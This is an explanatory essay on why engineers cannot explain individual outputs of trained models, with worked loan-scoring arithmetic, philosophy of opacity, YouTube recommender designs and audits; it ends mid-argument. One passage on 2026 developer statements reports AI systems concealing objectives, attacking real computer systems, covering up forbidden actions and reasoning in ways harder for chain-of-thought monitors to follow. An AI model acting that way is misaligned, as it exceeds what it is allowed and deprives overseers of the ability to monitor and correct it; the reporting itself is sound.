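# Why the makers of machine learning systems cannot explain specific outputs

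## What it means for a trained model to be opaque

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs without writing the rules for turning inputs into outputs. Programmers write a procedure that adjusts a set of numbers, often a very large set, until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples. The result is a trained model. Trained models include those that filter spam, rank videos, analyze medical scans and score loan applications, as well as the large language models behind chatbots.

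A trained model is opaque when people cannot say why it produced an output. Outsiders often face this problem because a company keeps its system secret, or because they lack the training to understand what the company publishes. But the engineers who built the model face it too, even though they can look up any number in it. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that computer scientists find it hard to say why a particular input led to a particular output.

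The phrase "black box" is ambiguous. Some writers use it for a system that people know only by its inputs and outputs, such as a credit-scoring service that outsiders can query but not inspect. Others use it for a system whose inner workings people can see but not understand. A trained model is a black box to its makers in the second sense.

### How a neural network computes, and how training sets its numbers

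A neural network consists of small units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear step. A common choice of step turns any negative sum into zero and leaves positive sums alone. With inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ and weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, such a neuron puts out

max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃).

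That number is the neuron's activation, and it becomes an input to the next layer. (Most networks also add a constant to each sum.) The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, although their activations can be inspected.

Without the non-linear step, a network of a hundred layers could do no more than a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. The step lets a network treat the same fact differently in different cases, which is why networks can fit complicated patterns. It also makes the reasons for a specific output harder to give.

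Training sets the weights, usually starting from random values. The training program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the recorded answer, and computes an error score. Then it changes every weight slightly in whichever direction lowers the error. For example, if a model outputs 3 when the recorded answer is 5, the squared error is 4. If one of the model's weights is 2 and multiplies an input of 4, raising that weight to 2.1 moves the output to 3.4 and the squared error to 2.56, so the program raises that weight slightly. In general, each weight w becomes w − η·∂E/∂w, where E is the error score, ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as w grows, and η is a small step size.

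The program repeats this over thousands or billions of examples. Engineers pick the number of layers, the examples and the error score. They do not pick the weights, and the error score usually takes no account of whether a neuron corresponds to anything a person would recognise. (The course of training is hard to follow in its own right, but its end product is enough to show the problem.)

### Two loan scorers

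Suppose two lenders use the same three input features, the facts about a case that go into the model. These are income and debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars, and years in the present job. Both lend at a score of 5 or more. An applicant earns $40,000, owes $20,000 and has held the job for one year, so the inputs are 4, 2 and 1. All the numbers are invented.

The first lender uses a linear formula:

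score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 1 × years

The applicant gets 8 − 6 + 1 = 3, and the lender refuses. Anyone who can read the formula can explain why. Debt took off 6 points, and the applicant fell 2 points short. Another $10,000 of income, two more years in the job, or about $6,700 less debt would have closed the gap. The same three weights apply to every applicant, so they also describe the lender's whole policy.

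The second lender uses a network with three hidden neurons, here A, B and C. This is its complete arithmetic for the same applicant:

| Unit | Weighted sum | Number passed on |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2×4 − 1×2 − 3×1 = 3 | 3 |
| B | −1×4 + 2×2 + 1×1 = 1 | 1 |
| C | 1×4 − 3×2 + 1×1 = −1 | 0 |
| Output | 1×3 − 2×1 + 4×0 = 1 | 1 |

The score is 1, and this lender refuses too. The table holds all twelve weights and every intermediate result, but it is still hard to know what to tell the applicant. Neuron A computes twice the income, minus the debt, minus three times the years in the job, a quantity that has no name in banking. Years in the job has a negative weight in A and positive weights in B and C, but B counts against the applicant and C counts in favour.

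To learn what would have changed the result, someone has to alter the inputs and run the network again. An extra $10,000 of income brings the score to exactly 5, enough for the loan. An extra year in the job lowers it to −4. With the same income and debt, an applicant with seven years in the job would score 6 and get the loan, and so would one who started this morning. If a loan officer told the applicant "you have not been in your job long enough", waiting one more year would lower the score, though waiting six would be enough to get the loan.

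The table does not show how much the debt mattered either. One way to measure this is to trace the debt of 2 through the active neurons and add up its effects on the output, which gives −10 points. Another is to set the debt to zero and rerun the network, which raises the score from 1 to 25, a difference of 24 points. Both methods are reasonable, and for the linear formula they agree, at 6 points. For the network they measure slightly different things, and the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either.

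### A trace is not a reason

The table is a trace, a complete record of the calculation that led from an input to an output. An applicant, a doctor or an engineer looking for a fault needs a reason, which is an account of what mattered and what would have changed the result. The linear formula's trace and reason are practically the same, but to get a reason from the network's trace, somebody has to do further work on it and make choices along the way.

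If the operator has logged the input, the exact version of the weights and any random numbers the system drew (language models usually pick their words partly at random), a computer can repeat the calculation and print each step. So when engineers say they cannot explain an output, they seldom mean that they cannot see some part of the calculation.

There is a fair objection to the loan example, which is that a network with twelve weights would not defeat a patient person with a pencil. As long as the same neurons stay at zero, the network behaves exactly like a linear formula. For the applicant above that formula is

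score = 4 × income − 5 × debt − 5 × years,

and it does give reasons, at least for small changes. But it stops holding once a change in the inputs switches a neuron on or off. Three neurons allow at most eight on-off patterns, each with its own formula, and a person can list them all in an afternoon. A layer of 300 neurons, given enough input features, allows up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, a number with 91 digits. Large language models have billions of weights.

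Philosophers of science argued over the same gap before language models made it famous. Paul Humphreys suggested in 2004 that a computation would become transparent if one imagined it slowed down until a person could examine each step. Kathleen Creel disagreed in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020). She pointed out that checking each step of a long enough program would take more than a human lifetime, and that even someone who finished might not understand how the steps work together or how much each one contributed to the result. She applied this to networks that classify images. Given the image and the weights, one could trace the response of thousands of neurons, layer by layer, up to the final label, and still not know why the network had classified the image correctly.

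The loan table supports her point on a small scale. Its difficulty is only partly due to its size and not at all due to speed.

### Secrecy, lack of training, and the nature of the model

The complaint that "nobody can tell me why" can have quite different causes. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at Berkeley, separated them in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), which much of the later literature builds on.

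Burrell's first form of opacity is deliberate secrecy. Companies conceal how their systems work to protect a commercial advantage, and sometimes for the better reason that a spammer who knew a filter's rules would evade them. Her second form is lack of technical training. Reading code is a specialist skill, so even if a company published everything, most of the people affected would not understand it. The third comes from the nature of the models, which she illustrated with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. She displayed each hidden neuron's weights as a shaded square to show which parts of the image the neuron responds to. A person asked how to recognise a digit would describe features such as a horizontal bar, a closed oval or a diagonal line. The network does not divide the task this way. Its squares show irregular patches of light and dark, yet it recognises digits well.

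Burrell, as quoted by Creel, traced this last form to a "mismatch" between mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". This seems true of the loan network too. Training adjusted the weights to lower the error, and a weight can do that without matching any reason a loan officer would give.

Disclosure, or an audit by someone sworn to confidentiality, can address secrecy, and education can address lack of training. If a bank published a large scoring network to an audience of programmers, neither obstacle would remain, but the programmers could explain its scores no better than the bank's own engineers can. For this reason, Creel writes only about opacity that affects even skilled and knowledgeable people.

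### The algorithm, the code and the particular run

For those people, Creel distinguishes three things that they may or may not know about a computer system.

*Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, meaning the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. Climate models often lack it. Over the years, their programmers add local fixes that make the model work but have no principled basis, and after enough of these nobody can state the rules that the whole model follows.

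*Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. A person can know the algorithm and still misjudge the code. For example, scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomical mapping project, computed the same model with two standard software packages. When they compared the results, they found coding errors that cosmologists had not known about.

*Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened in a single run of a program, on particular hardware and with particular data. For example, cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt their measurements, and studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal this.

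Creel argues that each of these forms of transparency can exist without the others, and neural networks illustrate this. A machine learning system involves one algorithm that guides the training and another that the training produces. Engineers know the training algorithm well because they wrote it. They can read its code, and they can record every multiplication in a run, so a trace gives them a large share of run transparency. But they lack functional transparency about the learned algorithm. They cannot state, at a level above the individual multiplications, the rules by which the network sorts its inputs.

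Opacity causes practical problems even when no customer is waiting for an explanation. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider keep about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions that their detector registers each second, and some of them have considered letting a deep network (a network with many layers) choose which ones to keep. According to Creel, nobody could then reconstruct why the network had kept some collisions and discarded others, a prospect some physicists called "a nightmare".

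### One output or the whole model

A request for an explanation can concern a single output or the model in general, and people often confuse the two. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton calls a model "simulatable" if a person can take the input and the weights and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Creel objects that following one path through a system reveals little about the rest of it. A very complex program may contain one trivially simple path, such as one where a bad input immediately produces an error message. She concludes that it is worth understanding both individual predictions and the model, and that "one cannot stand in for the other".

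In the loan network the slide would lead to a plain mistake. Near the refused applicant, each additional year in the job costs 5 points. An analyst who took this for the lender's policy would report that the lender penalises people who stay with their employer. But for an applicant with the same income and debt and seven years in the job, neuron A has dropped to zero, neuron C has become active, and the formula reads

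score = 6 × income − 16 × debt + 2 × years.

In this region, each year in the job adds 2 points. Both statements about years are true of the same twelve weights, but each applies only in its own region.

Knowing how a model behaves in general can also fail to explain a particular output. Someone might know that a model relies heavily on debt across all applicants and still be unable to say whether debt decided this application. A regulator looking for discrimination mostly needs to know the general pattern, while a refused applicant, who in some places has a legal claim to an explanation, needs to know what decided their own case.

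### What developers said about their own understanding in 2026

The best-known admission from an AI developer came in April 2025, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) helped to spread the sentence. Even a sceptical piece, Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth*, accepts it as accurate about the inner workings of connected neurons.

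The statements of 2026 are more specific, though several concern something other than single outputs. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in September that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". His remark is about what capable AI will do to the world, so it is weak evidence that developers don't understand the inside of a network. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests the company's alignment work, came closer to that subject in the same week. He wrote that auditing models for alignment, which here means checking whether they keep to the goals their makers intended, "is starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, including ones that look inside the model.

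In October Anthropic published the prospectus for its sale of shares. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so this warning should not be given too much weight. Still, the company was warning that its measurements could get worse while its models were growing more capable. Those measurements are of a general disposition of the whole model.

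By December 2026, two of the leading interpretability teams were no longer organising their work around fully understanding how neural networks operate. Anthropic's team had long aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms" of these networks by breaking them into parts that a person can interpret. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that over the past year the team had moved substantially towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, 2025) had reported a similar move at Google DeepMind, away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". These changes of priorities do not prove that the older goal is unreachable.

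Lindsey's post also deals with single outputs. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the team was spending much of its effort trying to find out why. He wrote that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. One source of evidence is the chain of thought, the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer. But Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

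## YouTube's recommender as its engineers and outside auditors describe it

YouTube's recommender picks the videos on a person's home page and beside the video they are watching. Google's engineers have published parts of its design several times, so outsiders can work out what the builders of a large deployed system could say about one of its outputs. The best-known description is *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016). At the time, YouTube had more than a billion users, and the models had about a billion weights, set by training on hundreds of billions of examples.

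The 2016 design has two neural networks. The first generates candidates by cutting millions of videos down to a few hundred. The second ranks those few hundred, using far more information about each one than the system could process in time for millions.

Covington and colleagues wrote about performance and do not discuss how to explain a single recommendation, or whether anyone could, so any conclusion about opacity has to come from the design itself. They describe their candidate generator as a deep version of collaborative filtering, which recommends items from patterns in what many people chose. Google staff came close to calling this design opaque ten years later, when Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Explainable Recommendations at Scale* that traditional collaborative filtering gives "opaque affinity scores".

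### Choosing a few hundred videos out of millions

The candidate generator treats recommendation as a multiple-choice question with millions of options: which video will this person watch next? It represents the viewer and every video as embeddings, which are lists of numbers learned in training, with 256 numbers each in the published experiments. Let u be the viewer's embedding and vᵢ the embedding of video i. The predicted probability that the watch at time t is video i, for user U in context C, is

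P(wₜ = i | U, C) = exp(vᵢ · u) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ · u),

where the sum runs over every video j in the collection. The dot product vᵢ · u multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, so it is large when they point in the same direction. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. Engineers call this formula a softmax. If there were only three videos, with dot products of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. A fourth video with a dot product of 2 would cut the first one's probability to 40%, although nothing about that video or the viewer had changed.

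To build u, the system averages the embeddings of up to 50 videos that the person recently watched. It does the same with up to 50 recent searches, after splitting them into single words and pairs of words. It combines these averages with embeddings for the person's region and device, along with their age, gender and whether they are logged in. It then feeds the whole row of numbers through several hidden layers, and the output of the last one is u.

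The engineers tried other ways of combining the watches, such as adding them up, and averaging worked best, but it loses information. Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers, one for cookery and one for chess (real ones have no such labels). Someone who watched a cookery video, (1, 0), and a chess video, (0, 1), would have an average of (0.5, 0.5). So would someone who watched two videos about chessboard cakes, each (0.5, 0.5), and their watch histories would be indistinguishable to the rest of the network. Exact ties must be very rare with 256 numbers, but after the averaging the network still has no separate record of what each video contributed.

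The engineers also withheld some information from the network. If a person has just searched for "taylor swift", the best guess is that they will next watch a video from the search results. But a home page that repeats someone's last search performs very badly. The engineers therefore discarded the order of events and gave the network an unordered bag of search words, so the candidate generator cannot pick out the latest search.

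Another input, called "example age", is meant to correct a bias towards the past. Training data covers several weeks, and a model trained on it tends to predict each video's average popularity over those weeks, even if the video became popular yesterday. The engineers added the age of each training example as an input. When the system serves recommendations, it sets this input to zero or slightly below, so that the model predicts for the very end of the training period. In a test on one music video, the model with this input closely followed the rise and fall of the video's popularity, while without it the model would have predicted roughly the average. The input has the same value for everyone at serving time, so it can affect which videos viewers get but cannot distinguish one viewer from another.

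Two shortcuts make this fast enough to use. Computing the softmax term for every video would take too long for each training example, so the training program compares the video that the person watched with a sample of several thousand others and corrects for the sampling. This is more than 100 times faster than computing every term. When a person opens the page, the system has tens of milliseconds to respond. It skips the probabilities, because the video with the largest dot product also has the largest probability, and runs an approximate search for the videos whose embeddings are nearest to u. In live tests, the choice of search method made little difference overall, but an approximate search can leave out a particular video even though its score was high enough for the list.

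### Ranking by expected watch time

The ranking network takes hundreds of input features, about half categorical and half numerical. According to Covington and colleagues, the most important ones describe what the viewer has done with the video being ranked and similar ones, such as how many videos they have watched from the channel or when they last watched something on the topic. The network also receives the name of the source that nominated the video and the score that source gave it. If the system recently showed the viewer the video and they did not watch it, the network tends to rank it lower the next time the page loads.

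The engineers chose to rank by watch time because ranking by clicks often promotes deceptive videos that people do not finish. They got a prediction of watch time out of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no events, with a small change. Ordinary logistic regression would learn the odds of a click, meaning the number of clicked impressions divided by the number of unclicked ones. (An impression is one showing of a video to one person.) The engineers gave each clicked impression a weight equal to the time the person spent watching, and each unclicked impression a weight of 1. If there are N impressions, of which k led to clicks, and Tᵢ is the watch time after click i, the model learns

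odds = ΣTᵢ / (N − k).

Now divide the top and the bottom by N. The top becomes E[T], the average watch time per impression, with unclicked impressions counting as zero. The bottom becomes 1 − P, where P = k/N is the probability of a click. So

odds = E[T] / (1 − P) ≈ E[T] × (1 + P),

which is close to E[T] as long as clicks are rare. Suppose the system shows videos 1,000 times and gets 20 clicks, each followed by 300 seconds of watching. The odds are 6,000/980, or 6.12, and the true average is 6 seconds per impression. If the same 6,000 seconds came from 300 clicks of 20 seconds each, the odds would be 6,000/700, or 8.57, which is 43% too high and would favour exactly the kind of video that the engineers wanted to avoid. They report that clicks are rare enough in their data for the approximation to hold.

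The score therefore has a plain meaning, which is the number of seconds of viewing the network predicted from an impression. The makers of many neural networks cannot say as much about an intermediate number. But knowing what the score means does not explain why the network predicted that number of seconds.

The hidden layers make that question harder, and the engineers measured how much they help. They had the model score a clicked and an unclicked video from the same page. If the unclicked video scored higher, they counted the clicked video's watch time as mispredicted. The model mispredicted 41.6% of the watch time with no hidden layers and 34.6% with three, which had 1,024, 512 and 256 neurons. The engineers stopped there because larger networks would have used too much server time. A network with no hidden layers is a linear formula like the first lender's in the loan example, although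 one with hundreds of inputs, many of them embeddings, would be much harder to read. When the engineers went back to weighting clicked and unclicked examples equally, the error rose by 4.1%.

Such offline tests guided the work, but the engineers always made the final decision using A/B tests, in which some users get a changed version of the system and others do not. Offline and live results did not always agree. The engineers wrote that there is "more art than science" in choosing what a recommender should learn to predict. They give sensible reasons for their main choices, but they had to try changes on the public to find out what those changes did. In Creel's terms, they had limited functional transparency about the model they had trained.

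### One recommendation from start to finish

Suppose a viewer has watched 30 videos about baking bread, 15 about repairing bicycles and five about other things. Her home page offers her a video about sharpening kitchen knives, and she asks why. (The viewer and her numbers are invented.)

The candidate generator averages her 50 watches and her searches, adds her region, device and the rest, and turns them into the vector u. The knife video's embedding is among the few hundred nearest to u, so the video passes to the ranking network, which uses several hundred facts about her and the video to predict 48 seconds of watch time. Two videos have higher predictions and the next one down has 45 seconds, so the knife video appears third.

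| What she might ask | What an engineer could answer |
|---|---|
| What is the system trying to do? | Show the videos with the highest expected watch time per impression |
| What did it use about me? | A list of all the input features and their values, if the system logged them |
| How did the video get onto the list? | The candidate generator nominated it, with a known score |
| Why is it above the next video? | The ranking network predicted 48 seconds for it and 45 for the other |
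| Which of my watches or searches brought it up? | Nothing in the design records this |
| Why would I watch a video about knives for 48 seconds? | Only the trace, with every multiplication in it |

An engineer could test the effect of the watched videos by deleting some of them and running the system again. Suppose the knife video stays on the page without the bread videos, stays without the bicycle videos, and disappears only when both groups are gone. Neither group was necessary on its own, so "because you watched videos about bread" is no more accurate than "because you watched videos about bicycles". Deleting a single video shifts the average by about a fiftieth and will often change nothing. The knife video might also move up or down because the new history brought in different competing videos. Methods exist for dividing credit among inputs in such cases, but they have their own problems.

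The engineer might suggest that people who bake also cook and need sharp knives. That may well be the pattern in the data, but it is the engineer's guess, because the network contains no statement of it.

### Several predictions in place of one

YouTube has since changed both stages. In *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, its engineers Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues (2019) describe a ranker that estimates both how likely a person is to click, like or dismiss a video and how long they will watch it. A formula multiplies these predictions together, with weights that the engineers tuned by hand, to give the final score.

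This made one part of a recommendation easier to explain. An engineer could now say that a video ranked high mainly because the model expected the viewer to like it, even though a click was not especially probable. But each prediction still comes from a neural network, and that network became more complicated. It contains several sub-networks, called experts, and for each kind of prediction a small gate sets how much of each expert's output to use. The engineers plotted these shares and found that predictions about satisfaction tend to rely on a small group of experts. The plot shows how each kind of prediction uses the experts in general. An engineer could also read off the shares for a single video, but would then have to work out what each expert contributes, because the experts are not labeled.

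Kumthekar and colleagues also dealt with a bias in the training data. People tend to click on whatever is at the top of a list, so a model that learns from clicks learns partly from the previous ranker's decisions. To correct for this, they added a small side network that estimates the effect of position during training and is not given the position when the system is live. This raised an engagement measure by 0.24%. They warned that there may be other, unknown biases. If some of the previous ranker's influence remains, a video is recommended today partly because an earlier version of the system put it at the top of other people's pages, and analyzing today's network alone would not reveal that.

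By 2024 the hand-made formula had gone as well. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, replaced it with small neural networks, with roughly 10,000 weights in all, which aim at a person's long-term satisfaction with the whole platform. The networks take the behaviour predictions as inputs and order the videos by

score = p_click / (p_click + p_leave) × lift.

Here p_click is the chance that a person who looks at the video clicks on it, and p_leave is the chance that they leave the page at that point. Lift is the predicted difference in future satisfaction between clicking on this video and leaving without clicking on anything. Suppose one video has a 5% chance of a click, a 10% chance that the person leaves and a lift of 6, and for another the figures are 4%, 2% and 4. The first scores 2 and the second about 2.7, so the second ranks higher despite its lower click probability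 and lower lift.

Engineers could give that reason, of sorts, for any pair of videos, but it is hard to check. On a single visit a person either clicks or leaves, so nobody can observe the difference that lift is supposed to measure. When the system has several goals, it updates the balance between them automatically during training, so an explanation needs the exact weights from that moment. In live tests, the first version beat the old formula by 0.21% on a measure of long-term satisfaction, and the click-and-leave fraction added another 0.66%.

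The system also occasionally moves a random candidate to the top of the list to collect data that depends less on its own past choices. An engineer with the right log could fully explain these placements as the result of a random draw.

### Recommenders built from language models

In the 2016 design, most of the weights were in the embedding tables. This was still true of YouTube's best candidate generator in 2025, where the neural network held only 0.4% of the weights. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a replacement that starts from Gemini, Google's language model, and writes the code of the next video much as a chatbot writes the next word. Its neural network holds 90% of the weights. YouTube uses it on several of its main pages, for both long videos and Shorts.

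The codes, called semantic IDs, replace an arbitrary number for each video. A separate model summarises the video's content as a list of numbers and finds the closest match in a table of 2,048 standard lists. It subtracts that match, finds the closest match to the remainder in a second table of 1,024, and continues with ever smaller tables. The matches, in order, form the ID. The engineers also trained this model to give similar IDs to videos that people often watch together. They then trained Gemini further on about 260 billion tokens (words, pieces of words and pieces of IDs), half from watch histories and half from text about videos. Finally, they trained it to predict which video a person clicks on next.

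When YouTube added PLUM's suggestions to its pool, clicks on the panel of recommendations rose by 0.76% for long videos and 4.96% for Shorts, compared with giving the older model the same number of extra places. PLUM also spread its recommendations more widely, with 95% of its impressions covering 2.6 times as many different long videos and 13 times as many Shorts as the older model's.

Semantic IDs make some things easier to explain. Two videos whose IDs begin the same way have similar content or audiences, so an engineer can tell what family a recommendation belongs to, which would be impossible with an arbitrary number. The model also reads about 100 watches in order instead of averaging them at the start. But its calculation is harder to follow. The 2016 candidate generator ended in a single dot product between a viewer and a video, while PLUM builds an ID one piece at a time, keeping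 several partial IDs as candidates and using about 900 million weights for each piece. Finding out which watches mattered is still difficult, and now it has to be done inside a language model. After its extra training, the model can also complete sentences about a video from the ID, so perhaps engineers could ask it to explain a recommendation. Whether they could trust its answers is a question about language models in general.

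PLUM only selects candidate videos. *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent description of how they are ranked. A large network predicts how a person will respond to each video, and a smaller learned policy uses those predictions to choose what to show. The engineers added predictions about combinations of behaviour, such as the chance that a person both saves and shares a video. Their reasoning is that clicking and saving go together for some videos but exclude each other for others, such as those people want to watch only once.

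YouTube's engineers trained the network behind the Watch Next panel to make four extra predictions, which the system ignored when choosing videos. The recommendations still changed, because the extra training altered weights that the network also uses for its other predictions. Valued watch time on the panel rose by 0.19% and low-quality impressions fell by 0.42%. The engineers hypothesize that the shared part of the network had learned a better representation of viewers. Explaining one of the changed recommendations would therefore require mentioning the extra predictions, even though the system did not use them to choose the video.

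Offline tests of the new predictions gave mixed results, and some of the old predictions got slightly worse, but every live experiment showed gains. Zhang and colleagues warn that live results "may be difficult to predict" and that finding a good set of predictions takes repeated trials. Each arm of a live experiment typically has tens of millions of users. The researchers can measure an effect of 0.05 percent across those users, but they have no comparable way to tell one viewer why her home page looks different. They suggest merging the prediction network and the policy into one, which would remove the named predictions between the two stages, the most readable part of the current design.

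### Reasons written for the listener

YouTube Music gives a reason with some of its recommendations. Gemini sorts a listener's full history into groups by taste, suggests artists the listener has probably not heard, and writes a sentence on why each one fits. The system stores these results and fetches them when the listener opens the app. In a live test, Liu and colleagues found that engagement with the app's discovery sections rose by 22.43%.

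The language model writes the sentence together with the suggestion, so the two may well be connected. But the stored suggestions join candidates from ordinary collaborative filtering, and the sentence covers only how an artist got into the pool, not why this song appeared today instead of others in it. In the quality checks, another language model scores how well each taste group holds together and how well the artist suits it, which does not explain the choice of song either. Better instructions raised the share of groups that passed from 64.8% to 74.4%. The failures included invented artists, such as "Gavin DeBardeleben", and made-up reasons. The system now drops any artist it cannot find in a database of real ones, but a false reason for recommending a real artist could still get through.

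Liu and colleagues say the sentences are meant to make people more willing to try something unfamiliar. A rise in engagement is good evidence that the sentences do this. It is little evidence that they are faithful, meaning that they match what the system computed, because a persuasive sentence would raise engagement whether or not it was faithful.

### What auditors learn from outside

Researchers without access to Google's code vary what an account does and record what YouTube shows it.

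Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, used volunteers to test how well YouTube's controls prevent unwanted recommendations. For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky analysed more than 567 million recommendations to 22,722 people who had installed a browser extension. The extension added a button for rejecting a video, and each person was randomly assigned to a group. Depending on the group, pressing the button sent YouTube a dislike, a "not interested", a "don't recommend channel", a request to remove the video from the watch history or, in the control group, nothing. The researchers then checked how often later recommendations resembled the rejected video. Compared with the control group, "don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of such recommendations, removal from the watch history 29%, dislikes 12% and "not interested" 11%.

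Random assignment makes this good evidence about the average effect of each button. But the volunteers were not typical users, and the results depend on what counts as a similar video. Research assistants made that judgment for a sample, and a trained model classified the rest. YouTube objected that its controls are not supposed to block whole topics. The study also does not show why one unwanted video came back for a particular volunteer.

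Other auditors use automated accounts, which they can create in large numbers and control completely. Muhammad Haroon and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 of them on videos with different political leanings and reported that YouTube then recommended videos that matched each account's leaning, especially to right-leaning accounts. But such accounts may behave unlike any real person, because a program does not get bored or change its mind. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this problem by having programs replay the viewing histories of real users. Some programs then continued with the videos the user had actually watched, while others followed the recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, the programs that followed the recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real users watched, and the difference was largest for users who watched the most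 partisan videos.

These two findings are compatible. Haroon's team compared accounts with different leanings, and Hosseinmardi's team compared the recommender's suggestions with what people choose for themselves. YouTube could offer conservative videos to conservative viewers, and those viewers could still seek out more of them than it offers.

An auditor would seldom find the reason for one recommendation by creating two identical accounts, changing one thing in the second and comparing their home pages. According to the engineers' own papers, the two accounts might fall into different A/B tests, the system promotes some videos at random, and its models train continuously on new data. A difference between the two pages may therefore have nothing to do with what the auditor changed. Auditors report averages because these effects tend to cancel out across thousands of accounts.

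### What European law makes YouTube disclose

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to set out the "main parameters" of their recommenders in their terms and conditions, in plain language. A platform must name the criteria that matter most in deciding what a person sees, give the reasons for their relative importance, and describe any options for changing them. Under the Act, these parameters should explain "why certain information is suggested", but a platform can meet the requirement with one general description for all users.

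YouTube says publicly that its recommendations use watch and search history, subscriptions, likes and dislikes, "not interested" feedback and answers to satisfaction surveys. This list closely matches the inputs and predictions in the engineers' papers. But it has no numbers, so users can't learn from it that blocking a channel worked more than three times as well as a dislike in Mozilla's test. The woman with the knife video could learn that her watch history counts, but not whether the bread or the bicycles counted in her case.

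Article 38 also requires the largest platforms, including YouTube, to give people at least one option that does not rely on profiling them. YouTube also lets people pause or clear their watch history. This gives them some control over the possible reasons for a recommendation, because a recommender that has no watch history for a person cannot base its choice on one.

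## Theory on why access to every weight does not give a reason

YouTube's engineers can inspect every weight in their recommender, but they would still have to guess why it offered a video about sharpening knives to a viewer who bakes bread. Computer scientists and philosophers have proposed several reasons for this. Some involve how training produces a network, some involve the kind of function the network computes, and one involves the servers that run it.

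### Nobody wrote the rule

A programmer who writes a loan rule by hand has a purpose for each line, so if the program refuses someone, the programmer can explain the purpose of the line that caused the refusal. Nobody had such a purpose for any of the weights in a trained network.

In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) argue that people do not properly understand training either. They call this learning opacity and trace it to three features that training shares with complex natural systems.

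One is sensitivity to the starting point. They illustrate this with a formula that biologists use for the size of a population from one generation to the next, xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ). After ten generations, a starting value of 0.51 gives 0.530, while 0.52 gives 0.996. For neural networks, they cite experiments in which the method of drawing the random starting weights changed the test error by up to 12 percentage points, or determined whether training settled down at all. Those experiments compared methods of choosing the weights rather than tiny changes in the weights themselves. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) tested tiny changes directly and found that even extremely small disturbances early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, and that the effect faded quickly as training went on.

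Another feature is feedback. How much each weight changes next depends on all the other weights, and that change then affects how much each of the others changes. Researchers therefore have no usable formula for the final weights of a realistic network and have to run the training to find them. The last feature is sensitivity to data. In one experiment that Stein and Raidl cite, altering a single training image too slightly for a person to see flipped the predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

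They conclude that these features are fundamental to how networks learn, so some opacity may be impossible to remove. Reducing it without building readable models from the start "might be a pipe dream".

I'd expect few engineers to dispute the three features, but the conclusion does not follow for single outputs.

 

People can be unable to predict the result of a process and still be able to explain that result afterwards. A bank could train a linear formula like the first lender's by the same step-by-step method, with each weight's change depending on the others and every training example affecting the result, and anyone could still read the finished formula. Stein and Raidl accept that researchers have complete access to the training process and can rerun it whenever they like. Researchers lack only the ability to anticipate its results. Learning opacity explains why engineers cannot answer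 a question about an output by remembering what they intended, but it does not explain why they cannot find the answer by inspecting the finished network.

### Inputs that matter only together

Suppose a bank raises a fraud alarm when a customer's card and phone are in different countries. Each can be at home (0) or abroad (1), and all four combinations are equally common.

| Card | Phone | Alarm |
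|---|---|---|
| Home (0) | Home (0) | 0 |
| Home (0) | Abroad (1) | 1 |
| Abroad (1) | Home (0) | 1 |
| Abroad (1) | Abroad (1) | 0 |

Neither input has an effect of its own. Half of the payments with the card abroad set off the alarm, and so do half of those with the card at home. The same is true of the phone. A network with two hidden neurons can compute the rule exactly:

alarm = max(0, card − phone) + max(0, phone − card).

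Now a customer pays with the card abroad while the phone is at home, and the alarm goes off. If the card had been at home, the alarm would have been 0 instead of 1, so by this test the card contributed 1. The phone also contributed 1 by the same test, so the contributions add up to 2 for an alarm of 1.

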